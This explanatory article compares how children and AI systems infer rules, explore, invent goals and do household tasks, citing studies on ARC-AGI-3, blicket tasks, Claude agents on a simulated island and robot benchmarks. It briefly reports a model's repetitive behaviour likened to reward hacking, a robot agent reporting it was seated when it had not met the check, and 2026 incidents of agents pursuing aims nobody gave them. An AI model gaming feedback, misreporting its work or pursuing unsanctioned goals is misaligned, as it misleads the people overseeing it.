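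Practice may also explain some of the rise. ARC Prize suspects that developers' models had been trained on so many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks that high scores no longer showed much adaptation. During one test, Gemini 3 used ARC's usual colour code without being given it. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 share few mechanics with the public ones, so memorised solutions don't help. But a model could still have been trained on thousands of other games that come without instructions. Many of the adults in San Francisco had presumably played video games before, so they may have benefited from practice too.

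### Why four-year-olds sometimes beat adults

ARC Prize's players were of various ages, but it gives no separate scores for children. The closest evidence comes from the first ARC benchmark, which consists of static puzzles. In 2024, Gustaw Opiełka and colleagues gave a child-friendly set of these puzzles to children, adults and language models that are now long obsolete. The children and adults both outperformed most of the models. Young children would probably struggle with the later levels of ls20, because many four-year-olds can't yet plan three moves when one interferes with another.

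To study how young children find a rule, psychologists use a blicket detector, which Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000. It is a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects, called "blickets", on it. Blickets can look like any other objects, so a child has to work out which they are by watching what the box does or by trying objects on it.

Under an "any one" rule, a single blicket sets off the box, while a "both together" rule requires two blickets at once. In 2014, Christopher Lucas, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues, including Gopnik, compared four- and five-year-olds with adults in *When Children Are Better (or at Least More Open-Minded) Learners Than Adults*. Some participants first saw that no object set off the box alone but a certain pair did. Then they saw new objects. One of them, D, repeatedly failed to set off the box alone, but D and another object,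 F, set it off together.

Under the "any one" rule, F must be a blicket and D is not. Under the "both together" rule, D's failures don't rule it out, since no blicket works alone, and both objects are blickets. Children who had seen the pair tended to apply the second rule to the new objects, while adults who had seen the same thing mostly chose only F.

Adults can make this mistake while reasoning correctly about probability, if they start out thinking the "both together" rule is unlikely. Suppose objects A and C each fail alone and then work together, and the box goes off four times in five when the rule is met. If only A is a blicket under the "any one" rule, the chance of this sequence is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, because A has to fail once and then work. Under the "both together" rule, the chance is 0.8, which is five times as high. A learner who thought the two rules equally likely beforehand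 should now give "both together" a probability of 83%. A learner who started with odds of 20 to one against it should give it only 20%.

Adults may start out thinking unusual rules are unlikely because single causes are so common. One switch turns on a light, and one key opens a door. Children have had less time to learn this, so they are more open to unusual rules. Gopnik and colleagues found in 2017 that preschoolers did better than school-age children on an unusual physical rule of this kind, and that school-age children did better than adolescents and adults. This advantage holds only for unusual rules, because adults' expectations help them when the ordinary rule is true.

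### Language models share the adult bias

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language model agents a text version of the blicket task. The agents chose which objects to put on the machine and then had to say which were blickets. They reliably found "any one" rules but often missed "both together" rules, even when the evidence for them was at least as strong. The bias appeared across model families, sizes and prompt wordings, and performance got worse as the task became more complex. The models' answers resembled those of adults rather than children.

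GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the bias from their training data. This seems plausible, since adults wrote most of it and the models may have inherited their sense of which explanations are worth considering. It also fits Gopnik's view of language models as a way to access what other people already know. GPT-5.5 made the same sort of error when it mistook ls20 for Breakout.

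The bias was fairly easy to reduce. The researchers had the model list many possible rules, then eliminate those that the results contradicted. This put unlikely rules on the list and kept them there until something ruled them out, without changing the model itself. Frieder's agent does much the same when it saves its ruled-out ideas in files. An adult who made such a list before touching the blicket detector would presumably do better too.

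The models in the 2025 study are old, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that the best systems of late 2026 would have little trouble with the study's task, which involves placing a few objects on a box. The ARC-AGI-3 games require players to combine mechanics in ways that no familiar game does, so a model that defaulted to the most common explanation would do badly. This evidence is indirect, though, because a game's rule can be unfamiliar without taking the particular form that adults find hard.

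### Exploring for information and for control

A learner also has to produce the right evidence. In 2022, Emily Liquin and Gopnik tested adults and children on a task in which trying an object could lose them points. Adults avoided the objects they expected to lose points, so they never discovered that their rule was wrong. Children expected the same losses but explored more, and they learned the true rule better. When Liquin and Gopnik gave each group the kind of evidence the other had collected, each learned as the other had. On this task, at least, the children's advantage came from what they tried rather than from how they reasoned about it.

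In ARC-AGI-3, every exploratory move lowers the score, so a child who pressed keys for fun would do badly even if they ended up understanding the game better than anyone else. The best first-time players explore briefly and then act on what they have found.

Researchers have several ideas about what guides children when they explore. One is empowerment, a measure of how much control someone's actions give them over what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between actions and outcomes:

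*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *A* is the action, *S*′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing between actions. Take a toy with two buttons. If one always turns a light red and the other always turns it blue, the toy offers one bit of empowerment. If both buttons turn it red, it offers none, because the child's choice makes no difference. A toy that flashes red or blue at random also offers none, however surprising it is. A child who wanted only surprises would prefer the random toy, while one who wanted control would choose the first.

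Eunice Yiu, Gopnik and colleagues reported in 2025 that children and adults are sensitive to how controllable an effect is and how much it can vary when they decide how to intervene. In an earlier experiment, Yuqing Du, Eliza Kosoy and colleagues had adults, children and AI agents explore Crafter, an open-ended survival game. People who made more progress tended to visit a greater variety of states and to gain more empowerment. The variety rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept growing. The link between progress and empowerment is only a correlation, since anyone who gets further in the game also gains more tools to control it.

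Exploring for control would help in a game like ls20, because a player who learns how to change each thing on the screen can probably produce the winning state once they recognise it. The program that won the 2025 preview competition did a crude version of this by looking for actions that changed the picture. But it treated almost any change as worthwhile, so it needed a quarter of a million actions.

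ARC Prize describes its games as a test of "goal-setting". "Goal inference" would be a better name, because the designers have already decided what counts as winning and the player only has to discover it. This is also easier in the games than in a kitchen. A level of ls20 ends when the player reaches the goal, which immediately confirms a correct guess. A child who puts the bills in a drawer and leaves the cake out may never learn whether the parent wanted that.

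A child with a blicket detector, a box that plays music when certain blocks are placed on it, can go beyond the experimenter's question. Once they know which blocks work, they might use the box to play music for a doll. ARC-AGI-3 gives no credit for pursuing a goal like this, and any move that doesn't help finish the level lowers the player's score.

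## Do AI systems set goals of their own, as children do in play?

Children at play often make easy tasks harder, for example by going down the slide backwards or crossing the dining room without touching the floor. Nobody needs the extra difficulty, so it is a fairly clear sign that the child chose the goal rather than getting it from somebody else.

In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested how reliably children do this by studying 38 four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum in the United States. One room had a box of stickers at the centre of a spiral path on the carpet. Another had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump to reach them. Each child went to one room to help and to the other to play. Before helping, children were told that the experimenter needed a pencil or some stickers. Before playing, they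 were told that she had paperwork to do and that they could play a game of getting the pencils or stickers.

When helping, 82% of the children took the easy route, but when playing, 66% did something more laborious, such as following the whole spiral or jumping for a pencil. One child went round the spiral five times, and at one point put the stickers back in the box before setting off again.

The extra effort was orderly. All 13 children who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took the long way to the stickers kept to the path. Chu and Schulz call this behaviour "conditionally rational". A child who is helping picks the action *a* with the highest value of

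*V* − *c*(*a*),

where *V* is the value of getting the pencil and *c*(*a*) is the effort. A child at play also avoids wasted effort, but considers only actions that obey a rule the child has just adopted, such as staying on the spiral.

Another of their experiments tested whether children knew they were choosing the harder option. The children had to look for an object in either a small or a large set of hiding places, such as one drawer or twelve. When they needed the object to make a toy work, about a quarter of the four- and five-year-olds started with the larger set. In a game of hide-and-seek, 60% chose the larger set, and 75% did in a repeat experiment. Yet about three quarters of this age group could say which set would be easier if they really wanted to find the object. Most three-year-olds chose the larger set in both situations, and fewer than half could say which was easier, so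 it is unclear whether they were making the search harder on purpose. In *Fun isn't easy*, Chu, Goddu and colleagues also report that children choose harder options when playing for fun than when trying to win.

These children didn't choose everything themselves. The experimenter told them to play and gave them the target, and the spiral on the floor suggested a rule. Chu and Schulz suspect that children told to do anything they liked would have done far more varied things, such as putting stickers all over the room, which would have been harder to measure.

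### A goal as a scoring program

One way to study invented goals more exactly is to write them as programs. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games for a simulated child's bedroom full of toys. They collected 98 games and translated each into a short program that takes a record of what a player did and returns a score. A simple throwing game, for example, awards a point whenever three things happen in order:

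1. the player holds a ball;
2. the ball moves through the air, with the player no longer holding it;
3. the ball comes to rest in the bin.

A player can make the game harder by adding a condition, such as standing on the rug. In one game, the player had to throw a block onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. These programs serve the same purpose as the cost function in LeCun's account of planning, except that the player decided what should count.

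People built most of their games from familiar parts. Davidson and colleagues found 126 different structures in the programs. The five most common made up almost half of all uses, while half of the structures appeared only once. People also applied common sense about objects, proposing games that involved throwing balls or stacking blocks but never stacking balls.

Davidson and colleagues then built a system that invents games. It scores each game with a weighted sum of 89 features, such as how well the game's parts fit together. The researchers set the weights by comparing the real games with copies damaged by random changes to part of the program. The system makes random changes to existing games and keeps a new game if it is the first of its kind or scores better than the current best of its kind.

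In a blind comparison, 100 people rated a sample of games made by people and by the system. When the system's games were of the same kinds as the human games, their ratings did not differ significantly on any of seven measures, including fun and creativity. Raters found the system's games of kinds that no person had proposed less human-like, less fun and harder to understand than the human games. Some of these combined parts that were sensible on their own but had no obvious connection, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks.

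The system only writes games. It has no way of playing them, or of getting bored with one and starting another.

### Machines that choose what to practise

Other researchers have built systems that do pursue the goals they generate. These *autotelic agents* generate possible goals, such as places where a block could end up, and select one. They try to reach it, check whether they succeeded and adjust their behaviour before repeating the cycle.

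The difficulty is in selecting goals. An agent that favours easy ones learns nothing new, and one that favours hard ones may fail forever. Many systems therefore use learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate on a goal has changed recently. In a simple version, the probability of selecting goal *g* is

*P*(*g*) = *L*(*g*) / Σ *L*,

where *L*(*g*) is the progress on that goal and Σ *L* is the total over all goals. Here is an invented example for a robot with some cubes:

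| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 98% | 98% | 0 points | 0% |
| Stack two cubes | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 80% |
| Throw a cube through a ring | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 20% |
| Stack ten cubes | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 0% |

The robot mostly practises stacking two cubes until it stops improving, then moves on. Designers also make it try other goals now and then, since stacking ten cubes may become possible later.

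A robot like this would soon stop walking the spiral, because it would learn nothing from walking along a line. The child who went round five times could already walk too, but kept going. For this reason, Chu and Schulz argue that rewards for learning can't fully explain human play. They suggest that a made-up problem is rewarding because it gives a person something to think about, and that thinking within odd constraints produces ideas that would not otherwise come up. This is speculation, and their experiments didn't test whether the children had any new ideas.

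In the robot's case, an engineer also decided that progress was what mattered. Some recent designs prompt a language model to suggest interesting tasks. Voyager, a 2023 agent for the game Minecraft, uses a model to propose its next task and saves working programs as reusable skills. This gives the agent more varied goals, but it proposes them only because its designers instructed it to.

### Thirty hours on an island

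Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left out that instruction. They gave each of 13 agents a simulated body on a small island with twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and several hills, the tallest called the Spire. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code. It received text descriptions of the island and could walk, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. The first message was just "Begin". Each run lasted 30 hours. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared the model's context window, but the agent kept its notes and any programs it had written.

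The agents built towers, climbed hills, spelled names in cubes and laid out constellations. One set up ten cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. They also developed different habits from the same starting point. Eight reached the top of the Spire, while one never got onto a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures on the ground.

Cloos and colleagues compared this behaviour with classic accounts of play in people and animals, and found four signs of it:

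| Sign of play | Example |
|---|---|
| Inventing rules and challenges | An agent tried to hop right round a ring of eight cubes without touching the ground |
| Repeating an activity with changes | An agent made a new figure every hour for 25 hours, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat |
| Make-believe | An agent arranged twelve cubes as a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in as the hour hand |
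| Pursuing goals for their own sake, and changing them easily | An agent cancelled its own juggling record and tried again under stricter rules |

The juggling agent had counted 50 rounds of throwing and catching two cubes. It then noticed that all 50 had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single cube needed to go up and come down. It had been catching the cubes just after letting go of them. Although nobody had asked for a record or was there to check it, the agent added a pause and then managed ten real rounds in about 31 seconds.

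Some of the play led to discoveries. One agent threw a cube while jumping and saw it go about six metres higher than predicted. It suspected that the cube had picked up some of the jump's upward speed. If so, a throw on the way down should go lower than one from a standstill. The agent tested this, and the cube did go lower. Five other agents worked out the same thing. The island's designers didn't know that throws worked this way, because an AI coding tool had added the rule when it wrote the simulation.

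### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 new agents that used the same model but had empty notes.

| Task | Experienced agents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 62% built more than two | 15% built more than two |
| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
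| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

Twelve cubes make only two five-block towers. To build a third, an agent had to know or discover that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three tasks stayed the same. The model never changed, so anything the agents learned was in their notes.

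Their notes also contained mistakes. One agent had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them into position instead. It built taller towers once the researchers deleted this note. The agent that never got onto a platform had recorded, as "verified", that jumping was useless for climbing, and told itself not to waste time trying. Other agents often climbed by jumping. Because each agent began every hour by reading its notes, an early mistake could stop the agent from running the test that would have corrected it.

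A child can also get the wrong idea about jumping, but would probably see somebody else jump. Cloos and colleagues suggest letting agents share their discoveries, since different agents made different mistakes.

The tests show that the agents picked up useful knowledge without an assignment. No group spent 30 hours on assigned tasks, so the tests can't show whether play is a better way to learn than practice. The experiments on the notes also covered only three agents, which the researchers had selected.

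### How much did the setup encourage play?

Besides the prompt "Begin", the agents had a file called SOUL.md that described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. It opened with "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that reads this every hour could be acting out a character rather than choosing freely.

To check, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter standing instruction, and found no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that the file didn't cause the play, although five runs could miss a moderate effect. The agents also still had the memory files, whose instructions to record what they had done and learned might encourage a model to do something worth recording.

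The automatic prompts are harder to dismiss. The model often ended its turn as if it had finished, and each time the software replied: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." In earlier trials, agents grew less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops, so the researchers introduced the hourly resets. Even with the resets, some agents answered several prompts in a row with just a full stop. The runs without SOUL.md kept both the prompts and the resets, so the study can't show how long an agent would have played without them.

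Language models also judged the runs. One read the records of each run and listed episodes that showed at least one sign of play. It was told to count only physical activity on the island and that it could report no episodes. It still found 495 in the 13 Claude runs, or about 38 per run. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored three Claude models without knowing which was which, and gave Opus 4.7 a score about five times that of Haiku 4.5, the smallest. A Claude model may rate a more eloquent Claude agent as more playful. But the records include every movement, so anyone can check, for example, that an agent stood on the clock face at four.

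Other companies' models played much less. With the same setup, including SOUL.md, the judge found about 22 episodes of play per run for Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and the group spent more of its time resting or tidying its files than the Claude agents did. Changing the model therefore affected play much more than removing SOUL.md did. The tendency to play seems to come largely from how a developer trains its model.

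### Six potions and nothing to gain

Agents on the island had endless things to do, so their choices are hard to compare with people's. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, used a much smaller set of goals. Their experiment was a game about brewing six potions, each with a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. On each of 144 turns, the player chose a potion, guessed its recipe and found out whether the guess was right. Players then took a surprise test on all six potions and two new ones, whose recipes they could work out from the others.

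The researchers ran five language models 50 times each and compared them with 175 people from an earlier study, who were university students rather than children. The students received no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes and didn't know about the test, so any effort to learn all six was largely their own idea.

To measure how widely players spread their choices, Molinaro and colleagues used entropy:

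*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of turns spent on each potion. A player who always chooses the same potion has an entropy of 0. One who divides the turns equally between two potions has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, and one who divides them equally among all six reaches the maximum of ln 6, or 1.79. The average for people was 1.67, which is about as varied as choosing equally among 5.3 potions.

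| Player | Entropy | Correct while learning | Correct in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |

GPT-5 did far better than people while learning but far worse in the test. It typically found the recipe for one easy potion and then kept brewing that potion. Someone who knew a single two-ingredient recipe and guessed the rest would get about 22% in the test, which was GPT-5's average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but less successful. The potion it attempted most was always the first on the list, and it usually failed to make it.

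Molinaro and colleagues compare GPT-5's behaviour to "reward hacking", or exploiting an easy way to get positive feedback. That may be too harsh, because the instructions described a game about creating potions and didn't ask anyone to learn all the recipes. If a player thinks the goal is to fill flasks, repeating a successful recipe is the best strategy. Most people didn't keep doing this, evidently because they wanted something else or got bored.

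Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It repeated its previous choice 53% of the time, compared with 54% for people, and got nearly every recipe right in the test. Its choices were less varied than people's, and it rarely tried ingredients in the systematic order that many students used. But its results show that a language model can spread its effort over several goals without being told to.

Some of the differences might come from how the researchers ran the models. GPT-5 used its minimal reasoning setting. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, it became more repetitive, with an entropy of 0.04, but its test score rose to 32%. Telling GPT-5 to act as a university student in a psychology study made little difference. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the original version through a web page and scored 18% in the test. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the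 study is better evidence of how much models differ than of what current ones would do.

### Things to do in a living room

Choosing from six potions is very different from inventing a game. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 176 adults, aged 18 to 65, a list of ordinary objects and asked them to imagine a room containing those objects and come up with at least three ways to pass the time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did the same task. In one version, it also received a particular participant's personal values and thinking style.

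People suggested a fairly even mix of sport, relaxing or doing household jobs, and mental or artistic activities. GPT-4o mostly suggested mental or artistic activities, which made up 74% of its suggestions when it had a participant's profile. When another person was in the imagined room, 58% of people's ideas involved playing together, compared with 24% of GPT-4o's. People's ideas included pillow fights. GPT-4o suggested playing the kalimba, a small thumb piano, about ten times as often as people did.

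Raters who didn't know the source still found GPT-4o's ideas more novel and slightly more fun. However, they only read descriptions. The comparison also used all 575 human ideas but only GPT-4o's first idea for each profile, which would have favoured the model if people's later ideas were weaker.

Lu and colleagues conclude that language models lack the values and bodily experience behind human goals. GPT-4o's suggestions fit that view. But the island agents, which had also learned mainly from text, climbed, threw things and went bowling once they had a simulated body. A chatbot may suggest few physical activities partly because it has no body to do them with.

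The potion and living-room studies did not include children, so they can't show whether AI systems set goals as children do. Children might choose a wider range of potions than students, since children explore a lot in other experiments, or they might keep making the prettiest one.

### Whose goal is it?

A sceptic could say that none of these goals belonged to the AI systems. The island agents knew about bowling and constellations from human writing, further training shaped what they tended to do, and a prompt started them. The differences between models support this view, since a goal that depends on how the developer trained the model looks more like the developer's product than the agent's choice.

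If a goal with outside causes can't be someone's own, then children have no goals of their own either, and the objection applies to them as much as to machines. A four-year-old who turns a cardboard box into a rocket has heard about rockets from somebody else, and didn't choose the genes and upbringing that make building things fun. In Chu and Schulz's experiment, an adult also told the children to play and laid out the spiral.

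Where a goal came from matters for deciding who is responsible for it, but it doesn't settle whether the child or the machine is now choosing. One argument for treating them differently is that a developer trains a model for a purpose, while nobody designed the child. But parents shape children on purpose too, and a child who loves the piano because of years of encouragement still loves it.

Asking who makes each decision is more informative. A child who starts tidying the kitchen unasked chooses the goal, works out the steps, checks the work and decides when to stop. The island agents chose to juggle, worked out how, and checked their work, throwing out a false record. But they couldn't decide when to stop, because the software prompted them to continue whenever they tried.

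The clearest difference between the island agents and children is that the agents needed prompts to keep going, while children keep playing without them, often even after being told to stop. This difference may be a poor guide to what AI systems could do. Developers train coding assistants to finish a job and hand control back to the user, so the agents could have stopped because of that training rather than because they had nothing they wanted to do. Someone could test this by training a model to continue without prompts and checking whether its activities stay as varied.

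Children also seem to care how their games turn out. A child whose tower falls may cry or refuse to build another. Cloos and colleagues leave open whether the agents felt anything. The agents' excited comments are weak evidence that they did, because SOUL.md encouraged jokes, strong opinions and well-placed swearing. Enjoyment matters to whether a machine plays in the full sense of the word, but it matters less to whether the machine can choose among open goals, which researchers can judge from behaviour.

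By that standard, the Claude agents did set goals of their own, in a setting where software kept them active and nothing else needed doing. But agents may also set their own goals when nobody wants them to. In several incidents in 2026, agents pursued aims that nobody had given them. Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions, and recommend that agents play only in closed, monitored worlds. Parents similarly let a child build a fort out of the kitchen chairs on a free afternoon, but not when guests are about to arrive.

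## Can robots do the household jobs a ten-year-old can?

A ten-year-old can help clear the table and load the dishwasher at a friend's house, even if they have never used that kitchen. They may have to spot a plate behind the fruit bowl, scrape it before putting it in the rack, and carry a wet glass without dropping it. If a bowl tips over and blocks the spray arm, they have to notice and set it straight. LeCun said in 2024 that no robot could do this. Robots have improved a great deal since then, but they still can't do such jobs reliably in homes they haven't seen.

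*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides this kind of work into five functions, which an agent repeats until the job is done. The agent recovers from a mistake by repeating them with better information about what happened.

| Function | In the kitchen |
|---|---|
| Perceive | Find every plate, including the hidden one |
| Anticipate | Predict that a full glass will spill if it tilts |
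| Plan | Scrape first, then load |
| Act | Grip the plate and slot it into the rack |
| Verify | Check that the bowl is still upright |

Agents that work on a computer also need these functions. But a coding agent can read the exact contents of a file and undo a bad change, whereas a robot can't see into a closed cupboard or undo breaking a glass. Of the 64 benchmarks Chen and colleagues looked at, only three directly test verifying and five test anticipating. Most just record whether the robot succeeded, so a low score doesn't show which function failed.

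### Writing a plan and keeping one's place in it

RoboBench does separate some of these functions. In one type of question, a model splits a task into steps. In another, it sees images from a robot's attempt and has to name the next step. *ACE-Brain-0.7* (2026) reports results for two leading general models and for a small model that its developers trained for robot work:

| Model | Splitting the task | Naming the next step |
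|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.8 | 39.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.5 | 34.7 |
| ACE-Brain-0.7 | 67.7 | 52.1 |

A language model assigned the scores, which run from 0 to 100. The developers reworded the questions, so these figures aren't comparable with other RoboBench results. The two columns may not share a scale either, so scores of 77.8 and 39.0 don't mean that the second task is twice as hard. The change in ranking is better evidence that the two abilities differ, because the general models are ahead on one and well behind on the other.

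Writing the plan is easier because it is much the same in every kitchen, and a model can learn it from text. How far the robot has got depends on what has just happened in this particular room. Here is how a dishwasher job might look partway through:

| Step | What has to come first | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the dishwasher | Nothing | Done |
| 2. Pull out the lower rack | Step 1 | Failed, because the rack slid back |
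| 3. Scrape the plate | Nothing | Done |
| 4. Put the plate in the rack | Steps 2 and 3 | Not started |
| 5. Close the door | Step 4 | Not started |

A model could fill in the first two columns without seeing the kitchen, but not the third. The right next step is an unfinished one whose earlier steps are all complete, which here is pulling out the rack again. A model that proceeded as if everything had gone to plan would choose step 4, and the robot would try to put the plate in a rack that wasn't there.

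The ACE-Brain team tested this explanation by taking the images away from a version of its model. The score for splitting a task fell by only 1.5 points, while the scores for naming the next step and judging whether a step was complete fell by 13 and 25. In another test, which used first-person videos, when the three strongest models chose the wrong next step, they picked one of the three steps after the correct one more often than chance would predict.

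General models are better at detecting that a robot has failed than at locating the failure. On a set of robot failures, Opus 5.5 scored 86 for detection but only 38 for location.

Training helps with some of this. The team added failed attempts to the recordings of successful jobs and asked questions about many moments in each recording. In one test, the models answered the same question about two moments that had different correct answers. The original model got both right in 16% of the 114 pairs, compared with 54% for a version trained on the new questions.

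### Ten models in simulated rooms

In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models act rather than just answer questions about images. Their Embodied Agent Arena tested ten models on 157 planning tasks and 182 manipulation tasks. In the planning tasks, the model combines ready-made operations such as "pick up" and "clean". In the manipulation tasks, it controls a simulated robot through programs or skills. GPT-6 Astra completed 80% of the planning tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon came second with 70%. The three models with openly released weights completed 19–31%.

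The results varied greatly with the kind of goal. The counts below follow from the study's totals and percentages:

| Planning goal | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science procedures and household tasks given in text or symbols | 94 | 84 | 72 |
| Household procedures in simulated homes | 40 | 29 | 30 |
| Sitting down | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Other goals, such as reaching a chair | 15 | 13 | 8 |

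None of the ten models managed to sit down. Astra and Gemini often got close to the seat and issued the command to sit, and in one case Gemini stopped after reporting that it was seated. These attempts failed the simulator's check, which didn't show which condition was missing.

Other failures were just as literal. In one task, an agent had to wash a bar of soap and leave it in a bathtub's basin. DeepSeek's model washed the soap but put it in "Bathtub", which the simulator treats as separate from "BathtubBasin", and met only one of three conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then moved the soap and completed the task. A person might reasonably count DeepSeek's attempt as a success, so some of these failures reflect the simulator's rules more than the models' ability to do housework.

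The best planners scored lower on manipulation than on planning. Opus 5.5 came first in manipulation with 48%, although it had also completed only 48% of the planning tasks, while Astra fell to 42%. In one test, a model had to reach five goals in a row. Anthropic's Fable reached the first goal in seven or eight of its ten attempts but never reached the third. Across all ten models, 65 of the 100 attempts hit an error in the program controlling the robot. The models got a program running again in 62 of these, but finished the sequence in only three. A program can run without errors even when the gripper fails to pick up the object. In another task, DeepSeek's model brought the gripper within 3 mm of its target position, but four checks in a row showed that it wasn't holding the ball.

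The samples are small, and each model attempted each planning and manipulation task only once. With 40 household procedures, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so scores of 29 and 30 are too close to separate the models. Opus's lead in manipulation also depends on the mix of tasks, and it disappears when each of the 13 task sources counts equally.

### The planner and the controller

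A large model may take seconds to decide what to do, but a wet glass can slip in a fraction of a second. Many robots therefore use two models. In *Helix*, the Californian robot company Figure describes its own software, in which a slower model interprets the scene and the instruction and a fast one adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second.

The fast part is often a vision-language-action model, or a component of one. Developers train such a model on recordings that pair camera images and instructions with a robot's movements. Given a new image and an instruction such as "put the plate in the rack", it produces a short sequence of motor commands.

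*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes how one system combines the parts. The action model predicts 50 control steps, and the robot carries out at most 32, roughly a second of movement, before looking again. A separate planner keeps track of the whole task. If something seems wrong, the system pauses, and the planner can use diagnostic tools to locate objects, follow their movement or check whether the gripper is holding anything.

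Suppose the robot is putting a coffee filter on a cup, and one edge of the filter's support ring slips below the rim. The planner has to work out that the robot should lift the ring, centre it and lower it again. Just telling the robot to try again isn't enough, because pushing down would wedge the ring. The system then combines the planner's instruction with the ring's position and a record of what the robot just did to alter the action model's next movements.

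The team tested a simpler form of this correction on a real robot making coffee. At one step, the robot succeeded in 14 of 100 trials when it simply retried after a failure, and in 94 when it retried with the correction. At another step, the figures were 8 and 82. However, the team had trained the robot to correct these two steps. A recovery can also cause problems later, for example if the robot picks up a dropped plate at an angle that won't fit the rack.

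### How often robots finish a household job

The largest current test is Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026), which has 100 household tasks in seven simulated houses. People operating the robot took just under six minutes per task on average, and competing systems were allowed one and a half times as long. He, Ye and colleagues, whose system came second, report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) that the winner completed 48.2% of its attempts at the official test. The 2025 winner managed 12.4%, with half as many tasks and a more generous time limit. The North Star, which won in 2026, came fourth in 2025 with 7.6%, according to Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

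Teams could train on 200 human demonstrations of each task in the same houses, though, and the test mainly changed where things were. Even moving things can matter. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) points out that in seven of ten test versions of one task, a tray of bacon started on a fridge shelf 41 cm lower than in any demonstration.

Robots are also inconsistent. The system from He and colleagues officially completed 41% of its attempts. When they took the best result for each starting arrangement from all the versions they tried, the figure was 80%. Most of the jobs were therefore possible for at least one version, but no single version was reliable.

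Scores that teams measure themselves can be too high. The Shanghai team reported 45% on the public BEHAVIOR tasks for its system with the planner, but an entry with the same name scored 32% on the official test. The entry without the planner scored 31%, so the planner made little difference there. The submitted versions may have been older.

*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) tested several ways of improving a robot model with a small amount of practice in a simulated kitchen. Every method scored 0% at loading the dishwasher, even though the model was tested in the same kitchen it had practised in. A system with more training might do better, but a ten-year-old wouldn't need to practise in that kitchen first.

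Figure makes the strongest claim about unfamiliar homes. It says a robot running its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 homes it had never entered, compared with 9% for a version not trained on the company's large dataset of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). The scoring was strict, according to the Chinese report *Figure Rented 30 Homes to Test Its Robots on Housework* (Tencent Technology). To tidy a living room, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys. It got no credit for finishing part of a job, and a trial failed if a person intervened even once for safety.

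Figure's robot had already learned these three chores (tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed) in other places. The test shows whether it could repeat them with new rooms and objects, not whether it could do a chore for the first time when asked. The robot was also slow, taking over five minutes to fold four towels in Figure's video, according to *Figure's New Model Does Chores in 30 Unfamiliar Homes* (Zhidongxi, 2026). A person handed it the basket for the toys, but when it failed to grasp the last toy, it tried again from another angle. These are a company's results for its own product, and people elsewhere in the industry say the system doesn't generalise at all, according to the headline of a September report by the Chinese outlet GeekPark (2026).

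Tests of real robots have produced mixed results. The Shanghai team's action model completed 58% of trials on 12 tabletop tasks, more than twice as many as a widely used alternative. *MobiAgent* (2026) tested a longer job, in which a robot had to open a door, collect and throw away bottles, and clean a table.

| Test | Setting | Whole tasks completed | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEHAVIOR, best entry | Simulated houses used in training | 48% | Stanford's official test |
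| Loading a dishwasher | Simulated kitchen used in training | 0% | Researchers |
| Shanghai tabletop tasks | Real tables in five household settings | 58% | The system's developers |
| MobiAgent's cleaning task | Real robot | 20% | The system's developers |
| Figure's three chores | 30 real homes new to the robot | 56% | The company |

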